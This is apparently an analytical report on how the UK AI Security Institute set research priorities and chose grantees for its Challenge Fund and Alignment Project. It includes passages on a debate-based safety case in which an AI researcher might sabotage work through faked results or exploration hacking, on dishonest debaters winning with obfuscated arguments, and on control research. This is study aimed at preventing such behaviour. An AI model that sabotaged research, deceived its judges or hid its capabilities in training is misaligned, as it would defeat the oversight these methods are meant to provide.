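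AISI's lists of topics from before and after the change only partly support this. The 2024 examples included whether AI might reinforce social biases in the emergency services, whether unequal access to legal AI tools would cause problems, and how AI affects what children learn. None of these appears in the 2025 agenda. But the agenda includes threats to jobs, excessive reliance on AI, and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots, which have little to do with national security. The change also didn't stop the grants already in progress. AISI announced all 20 under its new name, including a study of privacy and wearable devices and a project to develop AI risk training for union workers.

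The government's stated reason for the work changed more clearly. In 2024 it had talked about protecting society from AI in general. When it launched the next scheme, it said the money would support the institute's "renewed security focus" and areas critical to national security. An applicant who studied, for example, errors in council decisions could still make a case for funding, but now had to make it to a body whose name and publicity emphasised security. The earlier NIH finding, that the similarity between researchers' work and a funding call strongly affects whether they apply, suggests that some would not have applied.

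### The Challenge Fund

The new scheme opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the money could fund between 25 and 100 projects. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the scheme's four challenges. Safeguards are technical measures to stop people misusing or attacking an AI system. Societal resilience covered much of what AISI had called systemic safety the year before.

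AISI explained its motive in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, written soon after the launch. AI capabilities were growing faster than the means of making AI systems safe. AISI wanted as much good research on the problem as possible, and its own teams could not do all of it. In alignment especially, it hoped to break the subject into well-defined problems and then direct the efforts of universities and companies towards them.

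The rules differed from those of the first scheme. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply and did not need a British lead, but businesses could not apply. Applicants had to show that the research would not happen without the grant. AISI assessed each application as it came in, whereas for the systemic grants it had set a single deadline and compared all the applications.

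This made the fund's planned process fast, which matters because a new model can make a research question obsolete within a year. Applicants would send AISI a short expression of interest and hear back within two to four weeks. Those shortlisted would then spend about two weeks on a full proposal, with help from an AISI expert called a Research Sponsor, and AISI promised a decision within another four weeks. The whole process would take at most about ten weeks, whereas the systemic grants had taken roughly four months from the opening of the call to the award, and nine months from Donelan's announcement.

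The fund had no research council partner, however, and AISI's grants page mentioned no outside reviewers at any stage of the process. According to that page, AISI staff set the topics, sifted the first applications, helped to improve those that passed and decided which to fund.

AISI thus had the most outside help with the systemic grants, where its staff had few methods of their own to favour. An independent panel and 150 outsiders read the proposals. AISI was only beginning to work on the subject when it launched the grants, and in the agenda it still called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025". By contrast, it had its own research teams for three of the Challenge Fund's four subjects, and those teams had views on which approaches were promising. Li's work on the NIH suggests that judgements made under these conditions would be better informed but also show more favouritism.

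AISI could reply that it brought in reviewers only when it lacked the expertise itself. That is a fair defence of the quality of its judgements, but it does not address their independence.

AISI did soften this by inviting proposals to the fund on any innovative topic in the safe development of AI, even outside its priority areas. The invitation was useful, but the same staff would decide whether an unexpected idea was good.

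### The agenda of May 2025

AISI published its research agenda two months after the Challenge Fund opened. Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan at DSIT, said the agenda explained "for the first time" how the institute's work protected national security. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said AISI wanted to share its thinking where it could and to "galvanise other research bodies".

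AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the document as a snapshot of current priorities. Six areas of risk come first:

- cyber misuse, or the use of AI in attacks on computer systems
- dual-use science, where AI that helps with legitimate research could also help someone do harm
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human control or act harmfully without oversight
- societal resilience, or how well the country copes as AI spreads through it
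- human influence, which covers manipulation and deception of people by AI

AISI added two research areas on better ways to measure what AI systems can do, and said it was exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material. The second half of the agenda covers three areas of solutions: safeguards, control and alignment.

The Challenge Fund already included those three solutions areas and one of the six risk areas, so AISI evidently knew its priorities by the March call but had not published them in full. It kept most of the research into risks in-house and offered the research into solutions to outsiders. This division seems sensible, because research into risks often needs confidential access.

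AISI said it chose what to work on by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made the risk notably worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation was best placed to deliver the solution.

Many of the systemic grants would have done poorly on this test. The Cambridge-led project on AI in the public sector, for example, fails or nearly fails on all three counts. Bad advice from an AI system could do real damage in a council office, but the damage would probably be local. An old or mediocre model could cause it as easily as an advanced one, and a university can study it at least as well as a government laboratory. The project may still have been well worth £200,000.

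The third consideration is also a strange one to pass on to applicants. It makes sense for AISI's own staff, since a government laboratory has little reason to repeat what universities do well. But a grant scheme exists to pay for work that people outside government can do better. If AISI applied the test literally to grants, it would turn away the projects most suited to a university. The Challenge Fund's rule, that the research would not happen without the money, is a better test for a funder. Pure mathematics relevant to alignment, for instance, can meet that rule but fail the other test, because it might never find another sponsor but a government office has no special advantage in doing it.

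This is probably because AISI wrote the agenda mainly about itself. Much of it describes work by AISI's own teams, and it ends with a link to job vacancies. AISI listed three main ways its research would have an effect: informing governments, developing international standards and advising AI companies. The list does not include funding other people's research, which comes up under solutions, where AISI said it would identify concrete challenges and drive outside research "through problem books and grants". A problem book is a collection of open questions, each precise enough for an outsider to start work on it. The alignment team went furthest with this idea and wrote a separate agenda.

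### What AISI withheld and who could change the list

AISI did not publish all of its priorities, saying that the sensitivity of its work prevented it from disclosing the full scope of its methods and objectives. It gave no details on dual-use science, one of the six areas of risk. Few people would want a government to publish the most promising ways to misuse biology, but the secrecy puts applicants at some disadvantage. A researcher could spend weeks on a proposal that AISI rejects because its own staff are already doing the same work in secret, and AISI might not be able to say so. An outside reviewer without clearance also could not judge how well such a proposal fitted the whole agenda.

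The systemic grants, by contrast, had required researchers to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence, though grantees kept the rights to their work.

AISI was open about the agenda being provisional. For each of the ten areas it described in detail, it repeated that the topics were only a sample and that it might expand the list "through consultation with subject matter experts and informed by government priorities". This is the closest thing in the agenda to a rule for changing it, and it leaves almost everything to AISI, which did not commit to consulting anyone. AISI offered consultation as a way to add topics but not to remove them, and there was no obvious way to object to a whole area.

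AISI also did not say who the experts would be. Most of the partners it named elsewhere in the agenda were in government or companies. It worked on cyber risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, and on crime with the Home Office and the police. It regularly discussed the control of autonomous systems with the leading AI developers and the wider research community. Partners in government and companies know a great deal that academics do not, especially about real threats, but they are less likely to question whether the institute should be working on those threats at all. AISI credited no outside contributors to the agenda, although it had credited some, without naming them, when it launched the systemic grants.

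The mention of government priorities has a parallel at UKRI, where ministers also set the broad priorities. But at UKRI, the councils and their outside panels, not ministers, choose which applicants to fund. In the Challenge Fund, as AISI described it, one office would both turn the government's priorities into research topics and choose the applicants.

### The Challenge Fund after the agenda

Three months after the Challenge Fund launched, AISI announced that it had rewritten the fund's list of priority areas to match the agenda more closely. By then it had received over a hundred applications. Researchers who applied in April and those who applied in late June were therefore competing for the same £5 million under different lists of priorities.

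This was awkward but understandable, because applicants had asked for a clearer programme and the new list gave more detail about what the research teams wanted. AISI improved other terms at the same time. It had planned to pay grantees only when they finished, which small organisations could hardly afford, but now agreed to pay monthly in arrears. It also published guidance on costs and held a second webinar where applicants could question its researchers. It encouraged people to "re-apply", so researchers who had been unsuccessful under the first list could try again under the second.

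Applicants could thus change the scheme's terms by complaining about them. There is no sign that they had a similar say over its research topics. AISI credited their feedback for the update as a whole, but took the new priorities from its own agenda.

The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, by 28 May 2025, but AISI named none in its June update. The fund closed on 1 August, according to two notices on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts. The second notice appeared on 3 July. Officials last edited both that October without recording an award. This is weak evidence that no award was made, because they filled in the forms carelessly. Both notices give 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the contract, and mark the opportunity as unsuitable for voluntary organisations, although AISI had expressly invited non-profits.

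AISI does not appear to have published the number of Challenge Fund awards or the names of the winners anywhere else. For the systemic grants, it had published every project's title, leaders and institutions, along with the number of applications and reviewers. Without the titles of the Challenge Fund projects, outsiders cannot check whether the staff who ran the fund favoured work like their own, or how many proposals from outside the priority areas were funded.

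Individual papers offer only occasional clues. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) uses annual reports to study how companies disclose their use of AI and its risks. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank AISI's Societal Resilience team for funding and for "guidance on the direction of this research". They do not name the scheme, so the money may have come from the Challenge Fund or a separate arrangement with the team.

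## How the Alignment Project's list of questions was drawn up, May to July 2025

AISI's alignment team published its own agenda on 7 May 2025, the day after the institute-wide one. The new team's job was to draft arguments for the safety of future AI systems and to fund outside research, and it planned to use the drafts to decide what to fund. Twelve weeks later, AISI opened the Alignment Project with eleven lists of research questions, and many of the questions came from this work.

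### From a safety argument to a list of gaps

The team first writes the argument a developer would have to make to show that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. It calls this a safety case sketch, because much of the evidence does not exist yet. It splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for someone to prove or test, and marks the claims that nobody can support. It then restates each gap as a problem in an existing discipline and pays people in that discipline to work on it. Pfau (2025), a member of the team, described this last step in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* as funding "as many shots on these subproblems as possible".

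AISI's *Alignment Team: Research Agenda* presented sketches as a way to coordinate a scattered field. Which research is most useful depends on what everyone else is doing, and researchers who don't know this tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test. A sketch shows which claims depend on which others. It also lets people work in parallel, since a learning theorist can work on one gap assuming somebody else will close another. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, and it particularly wanted people who had never worked on alignment.

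The team began with honesty because a deceptive system can hide the information that other safety checks rely on, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a plan might cause harm. The team also wanted mathematical guarantees that a training method produces honest systems if it has enough good data, training time and so on. It feared that it would learn too little about much stronger models from tests on current ones, and it doubted that anyone could fully verify a large neural network. This preference for theory appears throughout the July lists.

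Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked through the first full example. They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman system as a researcher. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks of human work and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, for instance through faked results. To rule it out, the developer has to defend four claims:

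- the system has learned to play a certain training game well
- playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time
- the system keeps this up once the company starts using it
- the few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster

The last claim is the easiest to put into numbers. If the system takes 10,000 actions between resets and gets one in a thousand wrong, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. If sabotage takes at least a hundred, the developer has a wide margin, even if the system chooses its errors to do the most damage. The argument only works where no single action can do great harm, and Buhl and colleagues accept that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems.

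Other parts of the argument are much weaker, and Buhl and colleagues left the box for evidence blank in two places. One blank concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best moves during training so that training does not reinforce them. They thought this was the main way the training could go wrong, but called that "mostly a hunch". They had no reliable way to prevent it. The other concerns whether small errors in the inputs could change the final answer. They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

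The team was looking for gaps in its safety case sketch, although a gap in a real safety case would be a failure. It posted seven experimental and seven theoretical problems from its work on debate, the training game in the sketch, and admitted that many were not yet concrete enough to work on.

### Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed training by debate in 2018. They wanted to solve scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward an AI system for good work when the work is too hard for people to check.

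*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with software. One AI system, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, where the code calls a software library, and claims the library behaves differently. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

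In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can reach correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But the original proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and without it a dishonest debater has a way to win.

Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 how Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, discovered the obfuscated arguments problem in experiments with people. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the background. She fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

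Prime numbers give a cleaner example. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the honest debater must choose a range that does contain one. That means finding a factor, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on it. If the honest debater guesses wrong, the dishonest debater truthfully defends the claim that the chosen range contains no factor, and wins.

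The dishonest debater's work grows slowly with the size of the problem, while the honest debater's can grow exponentially. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes the square of the size needs 10,000 steps, and one whose steps double with every unit of size needs about 10^30. AISI could therefore ask complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, whether any rules of debate let an honest player win with roughly as much computing power as a dishonest one. They could work on this without knowing anything about how companies train language models.

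### The prover and the estimator

A team led by Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a possible answer in June 2025. Irving was the only author from AISI.

Their protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob gives the probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error if she is right, and is penalised if she is wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

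Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to one point at most, and she gains very little. Under the new rules, Alice loses instead of Bob when nobody can find the flaw.

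Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If Alice presents a proof with 20 steps, all of which must hold, he can give each step a reasonable-looking 95 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, his estimates imply only a 36 percent chance that the whole proof is right.

An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot grow into a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ, which is an upper bound on the factor by which doubt can grow. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. If a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong, only half of all studies still support the drug, and the majority is gone. A 25 percent doubt about each favourable study can become a 100 percent doubt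 about the conclusion, so ρ is 4. For the 20-step proof, ρ is 20.

The value of ρ also affects how long training takes. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, a critic who guesses at random would expose a single hidden lie about once in 100,000 (10^5) debates, which is far too rare for a model to learn from. Under the new rules, the number of debates needed grows with ρ^5, or about 1,000 when ρ is 4, ignoring constant factors.

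When Alice has no stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical steps and keep the protocol for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

They proved that a good enough Bob exists, but not that anyone could train one. Their construction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. In 2026, Irving said the field still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

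### What AISI asked complexity theorists

Many of the questions in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concern these weaknesses. AISI asked whether anyone could make the estimator smaller, and whether constructing it had to take exponential time. It also asked whether a better protocol could restore the counterarguments that were in the 2018 version but that prover-estimator debate gives up.

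The list builds on the team's earlier work. It includes all seven theoretical problems that the team had posted in May, along with two that the team had borrowed from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in California. The first part of the list contains ten questions about debate, nine of which mention the prover-estimator protocol. Five of the list's nine parts cite the paper, and a sixth builds on another paper by Pfau and Irving. Only the parts on hidden backdoors, heuristic arguments and new approaches start mainly from other people's research.

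Pfau had argued in April that the method would still be useful if debate failed, because a safety case built on another form of oversight would need answers to much the same problems. That is plausible for exploration hacking, which could undermine any training method, but much less so for a question about shrinking the estimator in one particular protocol.

AISI also asked whether the paper used the right definition of stability. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the definition had caused an error in their main theorem. The original definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.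 Two of them name their funders in the paper, and neither names AISI.

The episode reflects well on AISI's decision to invite outsiders to examine its assumptions. But when the call opened, nine of those ten questions were about a protocol whose main theorem contained a mistake. If nobody had been able to repair the theorem, several of the questions would immediately have become pointless.

### When the human judges are wrong

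Debate also depends on its human judges. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but the AI system learns to exploit systematic ones. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78 percent of the time. If they all make mistakes on the same questions, the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* restates this problem as questions for psychologists. Does it help to give more weight to confident judges, or to let judges talk before they vote? When does more time to think improve a verdict? If a judge has AI assistants that are weaker than the system under review, does the judge ignore their advice or follow it too readily? AISI cites psychological research on several of these points and describes representative democracy as a special case of the problem.

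These questions are less closely tied to the team's own protocol. Of the eight in this part of the list, only the last involves a debate, and the answers would help anyone who trains AI systems on human ratings. But AISI took its inspiration from a 2019 paper on debate that Irving co-wrote, and in the next part of the list it asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants, which nobody had yet done.

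### The call of July 2025

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of public, private and charitable backers. Grants would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and the backers might consider larger ones. The project's grants could be several times larger than the Challenge Fund's, and businesses could now apply as well as universities and non-profits. Successful applicants could also get computing power from Amazon Web Services.

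A project had to address one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even if they attempt to, which is the subject of control research, or how to design systems that do not make such attempts. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work among eleven lists, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental:

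- Information Theory and Cryptography
- Computational Complexity Theory
- Economic Theory and Game Theory
- Probabilistic Methods
- Learning Theory
- Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning
- Cognitive Science
- Interpretability
- Benchmark Design and Evaluation
- Methods for Post-training and Elicitation
- AI Control

AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* aims to prove limits on what AI systems can hide or reveal about their behaviour. AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations. Individual specialists seem to have looked after some of the lists. Simon Marshall, an alignment team researcher who works mainly on complexity theory and debate, posted the complexity list online, and his colleague Edmund Lau posted the one on learning theory.

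AISI told readers to go straight to their own field instead of reading the whole agenda. Lau, Irving and colleagues later explained the reasoning in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. They estimated that all work on alignment to date amounted to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single new idea has sometimes made a problem that seemed hopeless easy, and they hoped someone from another discipline would have such an idea about alignment. Because scientists want well-posed problems, the paper argued that the field should state its problems in the terms of the disciplines it hopes to attract.

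This was a sensible way to recruit, because Myers found that researchers mostly apply to calls close to their past work. A complexity theorist who can answer an alignment question with familiar tools barely has to change research direction.

### What AISI admitted about the lists

When AISI posted the call on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, it said it had deliberately focused on areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also warned that some lists were more detailed than others. According to the Alignment Project's introduction, readers should not treat the detail as a sign of importance. Much of the difference arose from what AISI's own teams or their collaborators had worked on so far, which was why so many questions concerned debate.

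A public funder can reasonably look for underrated areas, because its money makes less difference to a topic that others already support. But AISI published no comparison of spending or staff by topic to show which areas were underrated. The term "underrated" fits complexity theory better than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which the team had called a popular route in May. Most researchers believe their own subject is undervalued, so a list of underrated areas drawn up by specialists in debate was likely to include debate.

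The note about detail is unusually frank and helps readers interpret the agenda correctly, but it cannot cancel the effect of the detail. A theorist who finds ten precise questions about debate can start writing a proposal immediately, while someone with a different approach first has to work out what AISI would consider a good question. If Myers's result holds here, the applications would have leaned towards debate whatever AISI intended.

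Newcomers may also have seen less of this than insiders did. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a later version of the introduction on the project's website, shortens the note and omits the remark about underrated areas and the explanation about debate. Researchers from other fields, who knew least about the team's interests, were probably more likely to read the website than the forum.

AISI promised to cover the other areas in similar detail in future versions. It has since announced that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so it has had no new call that would need an updated version.

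Applicants did not have to choose a question from the lists. AISI was "excited about funding projects" that addressed either of its two main questions in some other way, and for ideas it referred applicants to the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Few funders advertise other organisations' priorities. The three lists gave applicants an alternative to AISI's view of the field, though not a fully independent one, since Google DeepMind employed the lead author of the debate paper and Anthropic was one of the project's backers. The lists would have been little help to a researcher who thought the whole field was asking the wrong questions.

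The application rules were somewhat less open than the invitation, because a proposal from outside the lists was eligible but started at a disadvantage. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to choose the priority area that best fitted their proposal. Assessors would "particularly welcome" proposals that matched the priorities, and would also consider whether a project's outputs were in line with them. AISI encouraged anyone who was unsure about the scope to apply anyway, but it would decide what was in scope.

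### How readers responded

The size of the fund drew mixed reactions. Transformer, an AI news site, called the money a meaningful addition in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The new fund was worth roughly $20 million, while Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and Transformer's own main backer, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But £15 million was only a quarter of the £59 million that ARIA had committed to its Safeguarded AI programme. A reader said in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* that they didn't think £15 million was huge and found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

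Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, advertised the Alignment Project to users of Lean, a computer language for checking mathematical proofs, and said he wanted more experts in complexity theory. One user asked, "Why complexity theory?", and Irving replied with links to the agenda.

The most substantial exchange took place in May, under the alignment team's own agenda. One reader did not expect debate to work but was glad the team had still arrived at subproblems that would be broadly useful. The reader also doubted that anyone could define systematic human error precisely enough to build on, since every error looks systematic in a detailed enough model. The team replied that it could use a weaker assumption: judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, and the protocol should report uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer.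 It also agreed that some of its problems should be useful even without debate. The July list still included systematic error.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a fuller assessment in a talk to AISI's alignment workshop that October. *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version, describes finding good problems as the central difficulty he had faced in the field, which supports AISI's reason for publishing lists of them. Debate seems less neglected in his account, since it was the direction that OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about when OpenAI recruited him in 2022. He hoped to contribute to it, but the famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers apply to precise mathematical statements. Nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into such a statement, and he suggested that doing so was something like 90% of the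 problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this obstacle by letting the debaters consult human judgement at the end of the argument, instead of defining good behaviour mathematically. Their guarantees then depend on that judgement being right, which is the problem AISI had given to the cognitive scientists.

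## How 60 projects were chosen from more than 800, August 2025 to February 2026

The Alignment Project stopped taking applications on 10 September 2025, six weeks after it opened. It received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it announced the following February in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

About 7.5 percent of applications succeeded. AISI rejected almost 700 at the first stage and about 40 at the last. The alignment team, which had drawn up many of the research questions, read the applications at the first stage. At the last stage, the rules excluded the AISI experts who had coached the shortlisted applicants.

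### A 500-word case for funding

Applicants first had to confirm that they were eligible. Universities, registered non-profits and companies in any country could apply if they passed AISI's financial and legal checks. Companies might receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI said that the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. People without an employer could still apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money. PhD students could join a team but could lead one only if their university employed them. A grant could pay for a student's work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD. These rules are slightly at odds with the aim of bringing new people into the field, because students give up the least by changing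 topic.

AISI's application guidance limited the expression of interest to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs and chose the priority area their proposal mainly addressed.

A form like this takes an outsider little effort. An economist who has never worked on alignment might spend a day on an application but would hardly spend a month. However, applicants answering a question from AISI's lists had more of the 500 words left to describe their work, because they did not have to explain why the question mattered.

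Assessors judged each application on five criteria:

- relevance to the project's aims, with a well-defined problem
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
- innovation that goes beyond small improvements to existing work
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and some route by which others would use them
- the team's expertise and track record, and whether its budget was reasonable

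An application had to pass all five criteria, so a strong idea could not make up for a weak plan. Assessors probably interpreted actionability generously, since AISI told people at a webinar that it would evaluate the short applications "holistically" and went on to fund some very theoretical work. A strict reading would have been hard on pure theory, because a mathematician who hopes to prove a limit on what AI systems can hide may not know how a company would use the proof.

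The last criterion could also have worked against newcomers. Asked whether career changers could apply, AISI replied that applicants were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. If "the field" meant alignment, this would have excluded many of the people the project hoped to attract. The awards to economists and physicists suggest that a strong record in another discipline was enough.

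### The alignment team makes the first cut

After the eligibility check, AISI sent the applications to its Research Sponsors, the experts who would later help the shortlisted applicants. On 27 November, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising". People who had helped write the agenda therefore judged the applications at this stage.

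In its guidance, AISI had promised results by 17 September, which left five working days after the deadline to assess the applications. Even with only one reader per application, ten people would each have had to read 16 applications a day, or up to 19,000 words. Some applications must have arrived early, since the form had been open since July, and AISI set the date before it knew how many people would apply. AISI did not say in the announcement how many people read each application.

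The roles were almost the reverse of those in the Systemic AI Safety Grants, where outsiders made the first cut and AISI made the final selection.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Who made the first cut | over 150 external reviewers | AISI's alignment team |
| Share that passed it | about 27% | about 13% |
| Who assessed the shortlist | a panel of experts | expert reviewers and a moderation board |
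| Share of the shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |

It makes sense to let specialists sift the applications. Getting two outside reviews of each one would have required more than 1,600 reviews, in a field with a few hundred active researchers. Li's results from the NIH also suggest that people close to a subject are better at telling good proposals from bad ones. UKRI, which also has too many applications for the available reviewers, began testing triage by its own staff a year later.

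Triage normally removes only the proposals that have no real chance. AISI's triage kept one application in eight, so it almost certainly removed some good ones too. If the alignment team undervalued a whole approach, the final panel would never have seen the proposals that used it.

Rejected applicants could not easily spot such a mistake either, because AISI gave them no individual feedback. A cognitive scientist whose proposal failed could not tell whether the assessors had found the method weak or the topic irrelevant. AISI invited people to revise their proposals for a future round, but they would have had to guess what to change. Writing even a short note to each of the roughly 700 rejected applicants would have been a lot of work, but sending each a code for the criterion their application had failed would have taken much less.

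### Research Sponsors as coaches

The 101 shortlisted applicants each worked with a Research Sponsor on a full proposal. The guidance allowed four weeks for this, until 15 October, while the clarification document gave the usual time as three weeks. Sponsors could help narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and match the budget to the work. They also made a final check that the proposal met the project's standards before the applicant submitted it.

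The sponsors who had judged the short applications became coaches, which probably helped newcomers most. A physicist with a new way to train neural networks, for example, may not know which results would matter for safety, and a sponsor can quickly suggest an experiment that the physicist might not think of alone. Experienced alignment researchers need this help less, so coaching should narrow their advantage.

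It also gives AISI more influence over the research. An applicant who disagrees with a sponsor's suggestion has a strong reason to accept it anyway, because the sponsor works for the institute that runs the fund. Applicants with concerns about a sponsor could email the project team. After four weeks, the proposals might well be more alike, and closer to the sponsors' own interests, than the original ideas were. Comparing the 101 short applications with the full proposals would show how much the ideas changed, but only AISI and its reviewers have both.

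AISI then kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", the tendency to argue for a proposal one has helped to write. The rule seems right to funders and applicants who care about merit, because a sponsor who had spent a month improving a proposal would find it hard to compare it fairly with a colleague's.

AISI's experts became involved again after the grants were awarded. AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor, and tied payments to reports on agreed milestones. An ARPA-E programme director has much the same duties but also recommends which proposals to fund, whereas AISI's experts drew up the shortlist and others made the final choice.

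### The final panel and the moderation board

AISI's descriptions of the last stage differed slightly. In the guidance, AISI promised a panel independent of the assigned sponsors. In the clarification document, a panel would make recommendations and a "Selection Board Panel" would decide. Each co-funder could also score proposals by its own criteria. In February, AISI reported that expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed the full proposals in depth.

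A moderation board compares the reviewers' assessments across proposals. This matters when different people review different proposals, because some mark more harshly than others. If a strict reviewer gives a good proposal six out of ten and a generous reviewer gives a mediocre one eight, ranking by raw scores would put the mediocre proposal first. The comparison matters even more when cryptographers, economists and psychologists compete, since few reviewers could judge proposals from all three fields.

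When AISI announced the awards, it did not name the reviewers or the board's members, or say whether they worked for the institute. The rules required them to be independent of the sponsors but not of AISI, so a panel of AISI researchers from other teams would have qualified. For the systemic grants, AISI had named the panel's chair and given the number of external reviewers.

AISI had planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November but announced the awards on 19 February, three months after the last planned date. Some winners knew earlier. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, published news of its grant on 10 February. The process took more than five months from the deadline instead of the planned eight to ten weeks. Lack of money was probably one reason for the delay.

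### The shortfall

In his November post, Irving appealed to funders, saying the project needed another £13–17 million to support all of the roughly 100 promising applications. It had started with about £15 million, so the full cost would have been around £28–32 million, or about £300,000 per proposal.

By February, new backers had brought in £12 million. Almost half, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), came from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant was meant to pay for more of the "already-vetted" projects in the current round and did not influence the selection process. The other new partners included Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute.

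The new money covered between 71 and 92 percent of the gap. The enlarged fund could have paid at least 84 percent of the cost of the promising proposals, on Irving's figures, but AISI funded 59 percent of the shortlist.

There are several possible reasons. The final reviewers may have rejected proposals that the alignment team liked. Budgets may have grown once applicants worked them out in detail. AISI may have held money back for the second round, which it then expected to open in the summer. Some of the support may have come in forms, such as computing credits or venture capital, that suited only certain projects.

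The reason 41 proposals were turned down affects how much of a check the last stage provided. If the reviewers rejected them on merit, they overruled the alignment team on about four in ten of the proposals it had shortlisted. If money was the main limit, they mostly ranked the team's choices. AISI could settle this by publishing how many of the 101 shortlisted proposals its reviewers judged worth funding.

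### Was £27 million available or awarded?

Official sources differ on whether £27 million was the size of the enlarged fund or the amount awarded in its first round. In February, AISI described the £27 million as "total funding available". In its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government also described over £27 million as "now available", backing some 60 projects. By August 2026, the UK government's page on the scheme stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The Alignment Project's home page describes it simply as a fund of over £27 million.

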